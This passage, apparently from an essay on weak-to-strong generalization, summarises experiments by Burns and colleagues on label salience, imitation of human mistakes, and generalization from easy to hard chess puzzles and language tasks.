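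The best evidence on salience in a task closer to alignment comes from language models. Burns and colleagues trained students to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. With plain training, PGR was usually only about 10% and almost never above 20%. To make the task more salient, they first trained the models to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without showing them which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have taught the students something new. Even so, the result suggests that low salience was part of the problem and that developers can sometimes increase salience without better labels.

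A future model may still lack a suitable concept for weak labels to bring out. In their plan for aligning more capable systems, the team lists as an assumption that the concepts that matter will be natural enough to the model for weak labels to work.

The premise about copying mistakes is the weakest. Nothing in DINO's training particularly favored features that predict AlexNet's answers, but a model trained on human writing may predict people's mistakes very well, as Burns and colleagues warn. What a person would answer may then be a highly salient concept in the model, and it will fit human labels better than the truth does. No human label can contradict the rule of answering as that person would, whereas the minority images in Waterbirds do contradict the rule that the background determines the bird. The language-model students whose input included the weak label gained almost nothing.

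Unfamiliar inputs are also a problem, because the cases people judge poorly are often unusual. AlexNet's labels helped the DINO student far less on images from unfamiliar sources than on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

People might avoid this difficulty by labeling only the easy cases, where their judgment is reliable. Burns and colleagues tried a version of this with chess. They trained language models on the correct answers to easy puzzles and tested them on difficult ones. The models became better at puzzles on average, but on the difficult ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. In a similar test on language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often performed well across the full range of difficulty.
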